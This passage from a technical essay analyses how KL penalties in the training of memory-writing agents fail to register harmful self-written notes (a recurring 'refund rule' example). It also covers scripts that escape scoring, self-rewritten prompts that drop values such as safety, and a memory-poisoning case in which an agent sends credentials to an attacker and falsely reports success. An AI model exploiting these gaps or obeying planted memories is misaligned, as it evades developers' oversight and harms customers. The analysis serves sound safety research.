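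The KL term applies to the same tokens. The software computes it for everything the model generates, including each version of the memory, and divides the total by the number of generated tokens across all attempts at the question. The appendix gives the coefficient β as 0.001.

Yu and colleagues don't specify what the reference policy reads. In ordinary training software, the reference policy scores the same conversation the agent saw, which here would include the agent's memory. Each conversation then contributes a same-context divergence. But because the software also counts the tokens of every memory in the penalty, the terms for one attempt add up to the whole-history divergence.

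Suppose the agent always writes an unusual rule into its memory at the second chunk, and the reference model would do so in 1 attempt out of 1,000. Writing the rule adds about 6.9 nats of divergence. The agent then copies the rule into each later version of the memory. These copies add very little divergence, however long the document is, because the reference model also reads the rule and predicts the copying. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the model had the facts it needed after the third chunk and left its memory unchanged from then on.

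### What dividing by the number of tokens changes

Thirteen conversations of up to 1,024 tokens contain at most 13,312 tokens, so 6.9 nats can average as little as 0.0005 nats per token. A developer who watches the average would hardly notice the rule.

Dividing by the number of tokens doesn't shrink the rule's penalty relative to the reward, though, because MemAgent's formula divides the reward term by the same number. Each nat still subtracts the equivalent of 0.001 units of reward, so the penalty for the rule is 0.0069, while a correct answer earns 1. A gain of one percentage point in accuracy would offset about 10 nats, so the penalty does little to keep rare behavior rare. It does apply to the notes the agent writes, but it is so small that it can hardly restrict what they contain.

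*MemTrain* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses the same coefficient but averages differently. It trains the model before the model learns a specific task, by hiding names and numbers in Wikipedia passages and having the model recover them from its memory. Its formula adds up the KL over the tokens in each conversation and divides by the number of conversations. The 6.9 nats from the earlier example would appear as about 0.5 nats per conversation instead of 0.0005 nats per token. The agent and the exchange rate are the same in both cases, so readers can't compare reported KL values across systems without knowing what the software divided by.

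In *MemTrain*, Li and colleagues also train in stages, first with their own method and then with MemAgent's. One 7-billion-parameter model averaged 73.5% accuracy on long documents after both stages, compared with 55.9% after MemAgent's method alone. If the KL penalty in the second stage uses that stage's starting model as the reference, as is common, it doesn't count any change in note-writing from the first stage.

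### Penalizing only the notes, or only some of them

In *ReMem*, Qu, Chan and colleagues (2026) built a shopping agent that reads a customer's history a few purchases at a time and keeps a running memory of the customer's tastes. Their KL penalty covers only the memory tokens, with β = 0.04. They explain that the reward doesn't directly check the summary in each memory, whereas the final answer already has rewards for format and correctness.

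Applying the KL penalty only to summaries is a sensible way to keep them readable, but it lets the agent change how it acts on a memory without any penalty. A reward for correct answers restrains only the behavior it measures. A support agent trained this way could learn to grant refunds after reading ordinary notes, while its measured divergence stayed at zero.

The KL formula in *ReMem* also leaves the previous memory out of the models' input. Software that followed the formula literally would compare how the agent and the reference would have written the new memory if neither were given the old one. The formula for the reward term includes the previous memory, so the omission may only be a slip in the notation.

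*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two models. A memory manager receives a new fact and related entries from a memory bank, then decides whether to add, update or delete an entry or do nothing. A second model answers questions using entries retrieved from the bank. The manager trains first, while the answering model stays frozen, and earns a reward when the answering model gets a question right. The answering model later trains with the manager fixed.

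In the manager's stage, training rewards notes for their effect on a frozen reader. But the penalty depends on how unusual the manager's output is, which is a poor measure of how much the notes change the reader's answers.

In one example from *Memory-R1*, a user who had already adopted a dog named Buddy mentioned a second one, Scout. The untrained memory manager treated this as a contradiction and deleted the entry about Buddy, while the trained one updated the entry to name both dogs. The KL penalty works against this improvement too, because a reference model that is more likely to delete the entry gives the better update a low probability.

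Yan and colleagues include the KL term when they train with GRPO but show none in their objective for PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm. Managers trained with the two algorithms led to answers of similar quality, scoring 59.9 and 59.4 when a model judged correctness. The algorithms differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the penalty. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to build the memory bank for each of the manager's training examples. The manager and its reference therefore learned from notes written by a third model, whereas in use the manager reads its own.

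*MemHarness* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) keeps lessons from past tasks in a searchable bank. When the agent retrieves a lesson, it compares the situation the lesson came from with the current one, writes adapted guidance or rejects the lesson, and then acts. The training objective averages the KL term (β = 0.01) over all the tokens of an attempt, so it covers the guidance as well as the actions.

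The lessons themselves are a different matter. The model writes them by summarizing finished attempts, and Wu and colleagues don't make clear whether the penalty covers those summaries. If it doesn't, the agent can add any lesson to the bank at no cost, and both models later read it as ordinary retrieved text. The software also selects among lessons. Once the agent has retrieved a lesson at least three times, the software computes

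(successes + 1) / (uses + 2)

and periodically deletes lessons that score below 0.3. A lesson with no successes in three uses scores 0.2 and disappears, while one with a single success scores 0.4 and stays. This selection adds to the divergence in the same way as choosing among drafts, and token probabilities don't register it.

This gap may matter less for MemHarness because nearly all of its improvement came from changes to the weights, which a same-context penalty can detect. The trained agent completed 85.2% of household tasks with its memory and 83.0% without it, compared with 14.5% for the original model.

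In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) trained a small model to keep track of facts that change, such as where a user lives. After each session, the model rewrites a short notes field and never sees the session again. *Supersede* gives the learning rate, batch size and group size but describes no KL penalty. In a single run, correct answers about real conversations rose from 7 to 13 out of 78.

Even without a KL penalty, GRPO normally clips each update, which limits how far a token's probability can move from its value in the version of the model that generated the attempts. But that version is replaced after each round, so clipping slows the change without limiting its total size.

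| System | Tokens the penalty covers | What the reference reads | Does writing memory count? | Sum or average | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent | All generated tokens | Probably the same as the agent, including its memory | Yes | Average over all tokens | 0.001 |
| MemTrain | All generated tokens | Probably the same as the agent, including its memory | Yes | Sum over tokens, average over conversations | 0.001 |
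| ReMem | Memory only | The query and current chunk; the formula omits the old memory | Yes | Average within each memory, then over memories | 0.04 |
| Memory-R1 (GRPO) | Memory operations; answers in a separate stage | The new fact and related entries | Yes | One divergence per operation | Not given |
| MemHarness | All tokens of an attempt | Probably the same as the agent, including its guidance | Guidance yes, stored lessons unclear | Average over all tokens | 0.01 |
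| Supersede | None described | – | – | – | – |

### Code, tool output and the commands inside a script

For agents that use tools, training software keeps a mask, a list that marks which tokens enter the loss (the quantity that training minimizes). The mask includes tokens that the agent sampled and usually excludes text from elsewhere. In ReMem, for example, a separate model turns screenshots of product pages into text for a shopping agent, and the KL term covers only the memory that the agent writes after reading it. Masking tool output makes sense because the agent didn't choose those words. Without the mask, the software would penalize the agent for predicting a program's output differently from the reference model.

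When an agent builds a tool, the training software applies the KL penalty to the tool's code once, and after that only to the short calls to the tool. The commands that the code runs have no token probabilities, because a program issues them.

Suppose a support agent writes a short script that grants a refund in all 500 open cases, and the reference would write such a script in 1 out of 1,000 deployments. The script adds about 6.9 nats, the same as the refund rule did earlier. But with the rule, the agent still wrote out each refund, so developers could rescore those messages with the reference in the approved context and find 2.09 nats per case. The script leaves no messages to score, so developers would have to record what the program did to find the refunds.

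A mask can also exclude text that the agent wrote from the penalty. When an agent opens its notes file, the contents arrive as tool output, so the software masks them. Masking is correct if the software already counted those tokens when the agent wrote them. If the notes come from an earlier training episode, or from a summarizing step outside the loss, the software may never count them. Developers can check by tracing each piece of agent-written context back to when the agent generated it.

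### KL in the reward and KL in the loss

Training software can apply the penalty by subtracting each token's log-ratio from the reward, which was the usual method in early training on human feedback, or by adding a separate KL term for each token to the loss. The five systems above that have a penalty all put it in the loss.

The choice affects which notes an agent learns to write. Take an agent that writes a note m and then a response. Let R(m) be the average reward after that note, and let K₂(m) be the same-context divergence of the response. With KL in the reward, training favors notes with a high value of

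R(m) − β · ln( π(m) / π₀(m) ) − β · K₂(m).

With KL in the loss, the last term drops out:

R(m) − β · ln( π(m) / π₀(m) ).

To see why, consider how the average of K₂ can change during training. The agent can change its responses to the notes it already writes, or it can write different notes. In symbols, the gradient of the average is

Σ π(m) · ∇K₂(m) + Σ K₂(m) · ∇π(m).

A per-token KL loss produces only the sum on the left, so training adjusts the response but treats the note as fixed. When the KL is part of the reward, the algorithm credits later rewards and penalties to earlier tokens, so the sum on the right also appears. The agent can then increase its reward by writing notes that make its next actions more likely under the reference model.

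The refund example can isolate this incentive. Suppose the agent's rate of unrequested refunds is fixed at 60%, whatever its notes contain. The reference grants them in 60% of cases with the refund rule and 1% without it, and writes the rule in 1 deployment out of 1,000. The rule then earns the agent no extra reward and only removes 2.09 nats of divergence from each later case.

With KL in the reward, each later case multiplies the odds of writing the rule by e^2.09, or about 8. The agent comes to write the rule in 0.8% of deployments if one case follows, 35% if three follow and 97% if five follow. β does not affect these rates, because the two notes differ only in their divergence. With KL in the loss, the agent still writes the rule in 0.1% of deployments, the same rate as the reference.

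In practice the responses would change during training too. The next table shows the results when both the note and the responses reach their best values, with β at 0.1. It assumes that the loss follows the exact KL gradient and that the agent can adjust its behavior separately after each note.

| Reward per refund | Later cases | Agent writes the rule, KL in the reward | Agent writes the rule, KL in the loss |
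|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 57% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50% | 70% |

When refunds earn a large reward, the agent grants many of them even without the rule, and diverges from the reference by 2.09 nats per case. Writing the rule reduces the divergence to about 0.48 nats, so including KL in the reward strongly favors writing it. When refunds earn little, an agent without the rule rarely grants them and stays within 0.01 nats of the reference. With the rule, it grants refunds in 80% of cases, more often than the reference does, and diverges by about 0.09 nats. Including KL in the reward therefore slightly disfavors the rule when refunds earn little.

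Putting the KL penalty in the reward gives the agent an incentive to write notes that lead to low divergence later, and these are not always the notes that permit bad behavior. Putting it in the loss removes that incentive, but the agent still has the ordinary incentive to write the rule because it brings in reward. It also weakens the earlier guarantee that the whole-history divergence can't exceed 1/β, which assumed that training maximizes reward minus β times that divergence. A per-token loss doesn't do this exactly.

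Reward normalization can also strengthen the incentive. Some versions of GRPO, including those in *ReMem*, *MemHarness* and *Memory-R1*, divide each attempt's advantage over its group by the spread of rewards within the group. If every attempt succeeds and the KL is part of the reward, the attempts differ only in their KL, and dividing by the spread cancels the KL coefficient β. Training would then push at full strength toward the attempts with the lowest divergence, however small β was. Batches where every attempt succeeds are common late in training. Patel's run stopped automatically after ten consecutive batches in which the attempts in each group earned equal rewards.

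Averaging KL over tokens is also riskier in the reward than in a per-token loss. If developers subtract the average KL per token from the reward instead of the sum, the agent can reduce its penalty by writing more. A note that adds 6.9 nats in total averages 0.069 nats per token over 100 tokens and 0.0069 over 1,000, so the agent would gain from padding it with predictable text. A per-token loss doesn't create this incentive in the same way, because it treats the length of the text as fixed.

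No published experiment appears to have measured whether memory-writing agents respond to these incentives. Researchers could train the same agent twice, once with the KL penalty in the reward and once with it in the loss, and compute the probability the reference model assigns to each agent's later responses with and without each note. If the incentive matters, the first agent's notes should move the reference model further toward that agent's behavior, even where the two agents earn the same reward.

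### A penalty that pulls in the other direction

A KL term in the loss can also behave differently from the number that the software reports. For each memory token, *ReMem* uses the estimate

ρ − ln ρ − 1

where ρ is the reference's probability for that token divided by the agent's. Averaged over the agent's samples, this equals the KL divergence from the agent to the reference, as intended. But training uses the gradient of the estimate. When the software differentiates it on tokens that the agent has already sampled, the average result is

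−Σ π₀(token) · ∇ ln π(token),

which is the gradient of the KL divergence from the reference to the agent.

The reversed divergence mainly penalizes an agent for neglecting things that the reference does. It is much less sensitive to how rare the agent's own behavior is under the reference. Suppose writing the refund rule is a single choice, and the agent writes it half the time. If the reference writes it once in 1,000 deployments, the gradient with respect to the agent's log-odds is 1.73 for the intended penalty and 0.50 for the reversed one. If the reference writes it once in a million, the intended penalty's gradient doubles to 3.45, and the reversed one's stays at 0.50.

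Cohen and colleagues preferred KL because it is sensitive to rare actions. A loss built on this estimate loses much of that sensitivity, although the reported KL value would look the same. Using the plain log-ratio as the loss would be worse, because its gradient averages to zero on the agent's own samples and so would not pull the agent toward the reference model. The plain log-ratio works as intended when it is part of the reward.

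## Whether repeated self-rewriting keeps drifting or settles

Most of the refund examples so far involve a single note, but an agent may read its own notes, act on them and write again, perhaps hundreds of times. Small changes could cancel out over those rounds, or add up until the agent behaves very differently from the one its developers approved.

A developer could test whether an agent's behavior settles by saving its prompt and notes after every rewrite and running each saved version on the same test cases. If the behavior converges, late versions all act alike. If it fluctuates within bounds, versions 50 rewrites apart differ no more than versions 10 rewrites apart. If it keeps drifting, the difference grows with the number of rewrites between versions. An agent can also converge on bad behavior, such as granting every refund request.

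### Six models rewriting their own system prompts

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models tools for editing their own system prompts, the instructions a model reads before a conversation begins. Each run started with an empty prompt and repeated a loop:

1. The model reads its current prompt and a handover message from the previous version.
2. It drafts a new prompt.
3. It holds test conversations with a copy of itself that uses the draft.
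4. It records its findings, then adopts the draft, discards it or declares that it has finished.

Some runs had no goal. In others, Stroganov asked the model to make itself happier, or to make itself better in whatever sense it chose. He ran each model three times under each condition, for 54 runs in total. Most runs could last up to 20 versions, but he extended one GPT-4o run to 101.

| Model | Runs the model chose to end | Average final version | Drafts rejected |
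|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 2.8 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 3.0 | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 12.6 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 13.7 | 16% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 17.7 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 18.0 (long run counted as 20) | 4% |

The models chose to end 31 of the 54 runs: 15 of the 18 with no goal, 9 of the 18 aimed at happiness and 7 of the 18 aimed at improvement. Stroganov calls this convergence, but a model that stops after two versions may not have settled on a prompt, since nobody made it continue to see whether the prompt would stay the same. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5's last edit before stopping cut its prompt from 50 words to 8.

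In the longer runs, the size of each edit was a poor guide to drift. When Stroganov asked GPT-5.1 to make itself happier, successive prompts shared most of their words, but the text continued to drift. The model kept adding permissions, such as being allowed to feel glad, and in the longest run its prompt grew from about 400 words to about 2,800, an average of 11% per version. Gemini-3 Pro replaced most of the words in its prompt every time, but its changes looked more like bounded fluctuation. In one run it kept returning to the same few characters, calling itself the Weaver in versions 10, 14 and 19, and the Gardener in versions 5, 11, 15 and 20.

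The final prompts differed by model in other ways too. Both Claude models usually wrote short statements of values. Grok-4's improvement prompts accumulated civic virtues, sometimes one keyword at a time. GPT-4o's improvement prompts stayed at 200 to 300 words, but about 30% of the distinct words in each version were new. In a happiness run, GPT-4o had stopped referring to itself as an AI by version 10.

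Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most runs of every model, usually from the first version. However, 22 of the 54 runs later dropped words for at least one of four basic values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and acknowledging uncertainty). Final prompts from the same model shared more value words (average overlap 0.59) than final prompts from different models (0.48). This is modest evidence that each model tends toward its own kind of prompt.

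Because the weights stayed frozen, the same-context and whole-history divergences were both zero whether the prompt settled or not.

### Whether the answers changed too

Most of Stroganov's measurements describe the text of the prompts. The exception is a small audit of the improvement runs, which compared 76 pairs of answers from five of the models. For each pair, Stroganov took a question the model had used to test a new prompt and generated one answer with the old prompt and one with the new. The same model, using the old prompt, then picked the better answer without being told which prompt had produced each one. Stroganov counted a preference only if the model picked the same answer when the order was swapped.

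For GPT-4o, none of the 20 comparisons produced a consistent preference. GPT-5.1 preferred the old prompt's answer 8 times and the new one's 3 times, and 7 comparisons were undecided. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the new prompt's answer in 7 of 10 comparisons, but most of those 7 were against the empty starting prompt.

Stroganov concludes that GPT-4o kept rewriting its prompt while its answers stayed the same. The audit's 20 ties don't quite show this, because two equally good answers can recommend different things, and a judge that always favors the first answer would also produce 20 ties. The audit also compared only neighboring versions. If each rewrite of a support agent's prompt raised the agent's rate of unrequested refunds by half a percentage point, each comparison would probably miss the change, but 100 rewrites would raise the rate from 1% to 51%. Comparing the first version with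 the last would be a better test of drift.

Another weakness is that the models wrote their own test questions. About 78% of GPT-4o's test conversations involved routine requests and only 4% involved ethical dilemmas, so a prompt could change how the model handles rare, dangerous requests without affecting many of these answers. Stroganov acknowledges that the study used no outside benchmark. The models also had no customers or ratings, so the runs don't show how feedback from a job would affect what they write.

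### Characters that revise their own profiles

*MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studied rewriting in response to events. It placed 25 characters, all played by Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert where water was scarce. Each character had a fixed profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and an editable copy of that profile. Once a character had stored enough important memories, the model read both versions and some of the memories, then decided whether to revise the copy.

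Three runs of 40 time steps used different thresholds for how much a character had to remember before it could reflect. Five characters revised their profiles at the lowest threshold, two at the middle one and one at the highest. The average number of moral boundaries barely changed, but only 8 of the 75 trajectories included any revision, so this isn't evidence that the profiles had settled.

In longer runs of up to 300 steps, many characters died before they could reflect. A self-interested trader named Hale died without reflecting in six of nine runs, but revised its profile five times in one of the others. Looking only at characters that revised their profiles would leave out those that died before they could.

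The results also depend on how researchers count changes. In one run, the ruthless characters added nine more boundaries than they removed. The net increase fell to one when the researchers merged close paraphrases and counted only boundaries that protected others.

Ng and colleagues caution that a revised profile doesn't show that a character's actions have changed. In the longer runs, 27 of the 111 boundaries characters added were about self-deception. For example, one character resolved not to pass off inaction as strategy, but the study didn't test whether it then behaved differently. The simulation doesn't enforce moral boundaries, so researchers could compare what a character writes with what it later does.

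### Restoring the prompt but keeping the memory

If a prompt drifts, developers can restore the approved version. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested whether this undoes the drift when the agent keeps its memories. The agent, running on GPT-4.1-mini, began with a self-description that called for careful, thorough answers. Tallam replaced it with one that called for quick, decisive answers, then gave the agent five requests and let it choose what to remember. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories.

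The agent answered five workplace problems, such as whether to release a barely tested software fix. GPT-4.1 scored the style of its answers from 1 to 7, with 7 the most decisive.

| Self-description | Memories | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 |
| Edited | Kept | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Kept | 5.4 |

Tallam calculates the share of the change that remained as

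(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

This is a very small experiment, with five tasks, one model family and a judge from that same family. It also lacks an important comparison with an agent that kept the original description throughout. That agent might have stored the same requests and also scored 5.4, because the user asked for speed and in one request told the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness. The result suggests that memories can outweigh a restored prompt, but the memories may only have recorded what the user wanted, whether or not the description had been edited.

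Tallam later ran a pilot with GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using ten tasks and three repetitions. The pilot measured each answer's distance from the answer given with the original description and no memories, and did not use a judge. The distances below are between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
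| Edited description, no memories | 0.153 | 0.130 |
| Edited description, with memories | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Original description restored, with memories | 0.149 | 0.145 |

After the restoration, answers were on average about 80% as far from the original as answers with both the edit and the memories. The edit alone had moved the answers about as far, so the 80% may not mean a larger residue than 0.68. Adding memories to the edited description increased the embedding distance by 28% for GPT-4o-mini and 42% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On a second measure, which counts changed characters, the increases were only 7% and 3%.

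The pilot can't show that memories preserved the edit, because Tallam wrote them in advance. They were 50 generic technical questions and answers, unrelated to the edited description or the test problems. After the restoration, each model's input was therefore the same as if nobody had edited the description. Any remaining difference must come from the extra text or from ordinary variation between answers. Tallam accepts that the pilot can't separate a lasting effect of memory from general sensitivity to context, and plans a larger study that will also clear the memory or replace it with filler text.

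*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) has a better control for this problem. It tests each agent with no memories, neutral memories and biased memories, then subtracts the performance decline with neutral memories from the decline with biased ones. Every model it tested did worse with the biased memories, and even a small share of them could produce nearly the full effect. A memory's content can therefore affect performance, apart from the space it takes up in the context.

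Because the weights were frozen, clearing the memory as well would have removed the residue in Tallam's first experiment.

### Memories rewritten from memories

*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) has clearer evidence of errors that grow with rewriting. In its tests, a model repeatedly extracted information from stored memories and combined it into new ones. Over the rounds, the memories became less accurate about when events happened and whether they had happened or were only planned. In one case, a woman's plan to build an academy became a statement that she was already building it. Replacing a correct memory with a distorted one raised the failure rate on later questions by 84 to 93 percentage points in three models.

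We should expect such losses when a model writes each version using only the previous one, because it can't recover a detail that an earlier version left out, except by guessing. The data processing inequality, used earlier to limit the probability of rare events, implies that rewriting a memory this way can't increase the information it carries about its original source.

The same inequality applies to the prompt and notes that developers approve. Suppose two copies of an agent start with different approved notes and then rewrite them under the same conditions, using only the latest version and new events. The KL divergence between the two distributions of possible notes cannot grow. If it falls to zero, the two distributions are the same, and what the developers originally wrote no longer affects the notes. This argument doesn't apply to an agent that rereads its original profile at every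 revision, as the characters in MicroVerse do.

### A divergence that levels off

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that drift can stay within bounds. In one task, a model repeatedly rewrote a passage as three bullet points in a formal academic style while the user made increasingly informal requests, such as adding a personal anecdote. At each of eight turns, the researchers measured the KL divergence from the model to GPT-4.1, which received the original goal and the full conversation.

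The running average of the divergence leveled off at about 15.0 for LLaMA-3.1-70B and 17.5 for the smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B. The researchers also compared GPT-4.1 with itself and got about 0.7. An exact comparison of a model with itself in the same context would give zero, so the 0.7 probably reflects measurement error. The size of that error is hard to judge because the paper elsewhere reports GPT-4.1's divergence from itself as below 0.05.

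Dongre and colleagues argue that a restoring force keeps the divergence near a stable level. They fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b · D(t) + noise

If b is negative, the divergence tends to fall when it is above −a/b and rise when it is below. The line predicts no change at that value, which was 1.8 for GPT-4.1, 14.8 for the larger LLaMA model and 20.4 for the smaller one.

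But the slope can be negative without a restoring force. If the divergence varied randomly around a fixed average, independently from turn to turn, b would be −1 and the line would explain half of the variance. The estimates for GPT-4.1 and the larger LLaMA model were −0.96 and −1.05, and in both cases the line explained 49%. The data therefore fit a constant difference between two models, plus noise, about as well as they fit drift limited by a restoring force. Eight turns are also too few to rule out slow growth.

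A divergence that stays level can still be large. If the researchers measured it in nats, a value of 15 means GPT-4.1 typically gave the other model's output a probability about 3.3 million times lower than the model itself did. Much of this gap probably existed from the first turn, because different companies trained the two models. A constant divergence also adds up, as small amounts did over many sessions, so 15 nats per turn comes to 120 over eight turns.

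In a second experiment, the tested models played customers with fixed goals in simulated conversations with shopping and airline agents. Their divergence from GPT-4.1 averaged between 5.8 and 6.9 and showed no steady increase, but a judge model rated how well they kept to their goals at only 2.7 to 2.9 out of 5. Two reminders of the goal lowered the divergence by 6% to 12% and raised the ratings to between 3.3 and 3.4.

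Divergence may also level off because behavior has reached a limit. Suppose a support agent's notes gradually raise its rate of unrequested refunds from 1% to 100%. Its fixed-context divergence rises to ln(1/0.01), about 4.6 nats per case, and stops there because the rate can't go any higher. Divergence could also stay the same while behavior changes, for example if the agent switches from granting these refunds to closing complaints unread, and both behaviors are equally rare under the reference in the approved context.

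The reference may also drift, because GPT-4.1 read the tested model's earlier replies and the user's conflicting requests along with the original goal. If a few informal replies make another one more likely under both models, the divergence can stay level while both move away from the formal style. The original goal should counteract this, but the researchers did not measure by how much. Their measure falls between the same-context divergence and the fixed-context divergence, because it restores the approved goal but keeps the text that may have caused the drift. Scoring the same replies with GPT-4.1 in a conversation where every earlier reply followed the rules would show how far the reference had moved.

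None of the models in these experiments edited its own instructions or memory, and the goal stayed in the context throughout. An agent that rewrites its own prompt could lose the goal altogether, so the results may not apply to it.

### How long a test has to run

Two agents can look alike in a short experiment but behave very differently in the long run. For example, two support agents might each have a 1% chance of adding the refund rule whenever they rewrite notes that lack it. One never deletes the rule, while the other has a 1% chance of deleting it at each rewrite.

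| Rewrites | Notes contain the rule, agent never deletes it | Notes contain the rule, agent sometimes deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 500 | 99% | 50% |

The agent that never deletes the rule eventually settles on keeping it, while the other adds and deletes the rule indefinitely and has it in its notes half the time. Telling them apart after eight rewrites would take roughly 160,000 runs of each agent, assuming a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. After 100 rewrites, about 100 runs of each would be enough.

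Developers could save time by starting both agents with the refund rule already in their notes. After eight rewrites, the agent that never deletes the rule would still have it in every run, while the other would have lost it in about 7.5% of runs. About 100 runs of each would again be enough to tell them apart. Developers could use the same method to check whether a real agent corrects bad notes or leaves them in place. They would also need to test what the agent does with each version of its notes, since it might delete the sentence about refunds but keep granting them because of something else in the notes.

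## Other ways to anchor the penalty

A same-context penalty doesn't catch the refund rule because the rule is in the reference model's context too. Developers could remove the rule from that context, test the rule's effects before the agent relies on it, or replace the reference with a more cautious model. Researchers have tried parts of these approaches, though mostly on systems that don't write their own notes.

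### A reference that reads only the approved context

Developers could penalize the fixed-context divergence, where the reference gets only the approved context. The refund rule then adds 2.09 nats in every case. This penalty takes little compute, but it also discourages useful notes, such as the earlier address note.

To see what makes up the penalty, suppose many copies of the agent run with different notes. For a task x, let π̄ be the average of their policies, weighted by how often each note occurs. The log-ratio for any response splits in two:

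ln[ π(y | m, x) / π₀(y | m₀, x) ] = ln[ π(y | m, x) / π̄(y | x) ] + ln[ π̄(y | x) / π₀(y | m₀, x) ]

Averaging over the notes and responses gives

average fixed-context divergence = I(m; y | x) + KL( π̄(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | m₀, x) )

where I is the mutual information between the note and the response, which measures how much knowing the note helps to predict what the agent does. The KL term measures how far the agent's average behavior has moved from the reference. Galashov and colleagues derive their lower bound on the penalty this way, by noting that the KL term can't be negative.

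The table applies the identity to single cases. It assumes a million equally likely addresses and a reference that guesses among them at random.

| Notes across deployments | Average penalty (nats) | Mutual information | Average behavior against reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund rule in all of them | 2.09 | 0 | 2.09 |
| Refund rule in half | 1.05 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Refund rule in 1 out of 100 | 0.0209 | 0.0194 | 0.0015 |
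| A different customer's address in each | 13.8 | 13.8 | 0 |

When every deployment has the refund rule, the note never varies, so it carries no information about the response and the whole penalty comes from the change in average behavior. None of the penalty for the address comes from such a change, because each copy writes its own customer's address, but on average the copies write each address as often as the reference does. Developers could therefore try penalizing only the change in average behavior, which would not penalize the address. However, if they measured that change one case at a time, they would almost miss a rule that appears in 1 deployment out of 100.

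Measuring divergence over whole deployments would detect the rare rule. Li, Hong and Lan (2026) prove in *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* that if a piece of added context can take at most V values, a model's entire output can carry at most ln V nats of information about it. A refund rule is either present or absent, so it contributes at most ln 2, or 0.69, nats of mutual information, however many cases follow. If 1 deployment out of 100 has the rule, the fixed-context divergence over 500 cases averages about 10.5 nats per deployment, so nearly all of it comes from the change in average behavior.

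This correction has problems too. If the agent writes the same address on ten labels and the reference sees none of the earlier labels, only the first 13.8 nats count as mutual information, and the other 124 look like a change in average behavior. The average policy would also take a lot of compute to calculate, because the software would have to score each deployment's responses with the notes from many other deployments. No published experiment appears to have tried this correction.

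A note's effect also depends heavily on how detailed it is. Li and colleagues took 1,024 responses per benchmark from Qwen3-8B and measured how much adding context changed each token's log-probability. Full worked solutions changed it by an average of 0.90 nats on one mathematics benchmark and 0.53 on another. Answers without the working changed it by only 0.089 and 0.039 nats, mostly near the end of the response, even though the answer determines whether the response is right. A fixed-context penalty might therefore penalize a long worked example in an agent's notes much more heavily than a one-line rule.

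The precedent for this approach is work by Tirumala and colleagues, who trained a simulated four-legged body to push a box to one target and then walk to another. Training went better with a reference that received only part of the agent's information than with one that received all of it. They suggest that the restricted reference kept the agent from settling for the easier walking task.

However, their reference learned from the agent during training, and they show that the best restricted reference is the agent's average policy. With that reference, the KL term in the identity is zero. A refund rule that had spread to every deployment would then add nothing to the penalty, so developers who want to catch such rules need to keep the reference fixed.

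### Facts without instructions

A less severe option is to let the reference read the facts and observations in the agent's notes but not the instructions the agent wrote for itself. If f stands for the recorded facts and g for the self-written instructions, the penalty becomes

KL( π(· | m₀, f, g, x) ‖ π₀(· | m₀, f, x) ).

The customer's address would then cost almost nothing, while the refund rule would still add about 2.09 nats per case.

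The method of Tirumala and colleagues allows any division of this kind, and one of their experiments shows that the choice affects which behaviors go unpenalized. They trained a low-level controller that the agent and the reference shared, so the penalty didn't apply to any behavior the controller learned. The controller learned to move in various directions when it received information only about the agent's body, but learned to walk up to a box and push it when it also received information about the box.

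Notes are hard to divide into facts and instructions. "Customers who received refunds gave an average rating of 98" is a fact, but it may lead a model to grant refunds. Shao and colleagues found that records of past cases led models to harmful choices, although the prompts also encouraged high ratings. If the agent and the reference both grant refunds in 60% of cases after reading this record, the penalty is zero. Training would also encourage the agent to write its rules as facts, since only instructions would be penalized. Yet developers would want the agent to keep some instructions, such as "start the database before running the tests."

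Harmful notes can also look like routine facts. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline-booking agent that retrieves five memories before making a payment. One ordinary-looking memory contains the address of an attacker's payment service. The agent sends the customer's credentials there and reports a successful booking. Another memory is harmless but scores as more suspicious on several automatic measures.

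Developers could instead divide the notes by origin. The scaffold can track which text came from a customer or a command and which the model generated, so it could give the reference the original messages and withhold everything the agent wrote. The reference would have the address from the customer's message, and the agent couldn't disguise a rule by rewording it.

But the agent still influences what it observes. It might save only the cases in which a refund earned a high rating, or write a tool that prints only those cases. Giving the reference a complete log would prevent the agent from choosing the evidence. But after months of use, the log would no longer fit in the model's context window, so developers would have to build a separate search system for the reference.

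### Comparing actions with and without a note

Developers can test what a note does instead of classifying it. Before the agent saves the note, they could run the agent on a fixed set of cases with and without the note and compare its actions. The refund rule would be obvious after 20 cases in each condition, with about 12 unrequested refunds with the note and 0 or 1 without it. Developers would need about 280 cases in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a note that raised the rate from 1% to 5%.

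DriftGuard uses such comparisons to detect harmful memories, though it checks them when the agent retrieves them, not when it saves them. Pan and colleagues first build training data by replaying an agent's recorded tasks:

1. The software restores the state just before an action, when the agent has four retrieved memories.
2. A language model rewrites one memory to remove any suspected harmful instruction or association, while trying to keep the useful facts.
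3. The agent continues the task to the end, once with the original memory and once with the rewritten one. Both runs use the same model, settings, tools and random seed.
4. The software records whether the rewrite changed the next action, stopped an attack, prevented a policy violation, or allowed the agent to complete a task it had failed.
5. It repeats the comparison three times and takes a majority vote on each of these four outcomes.

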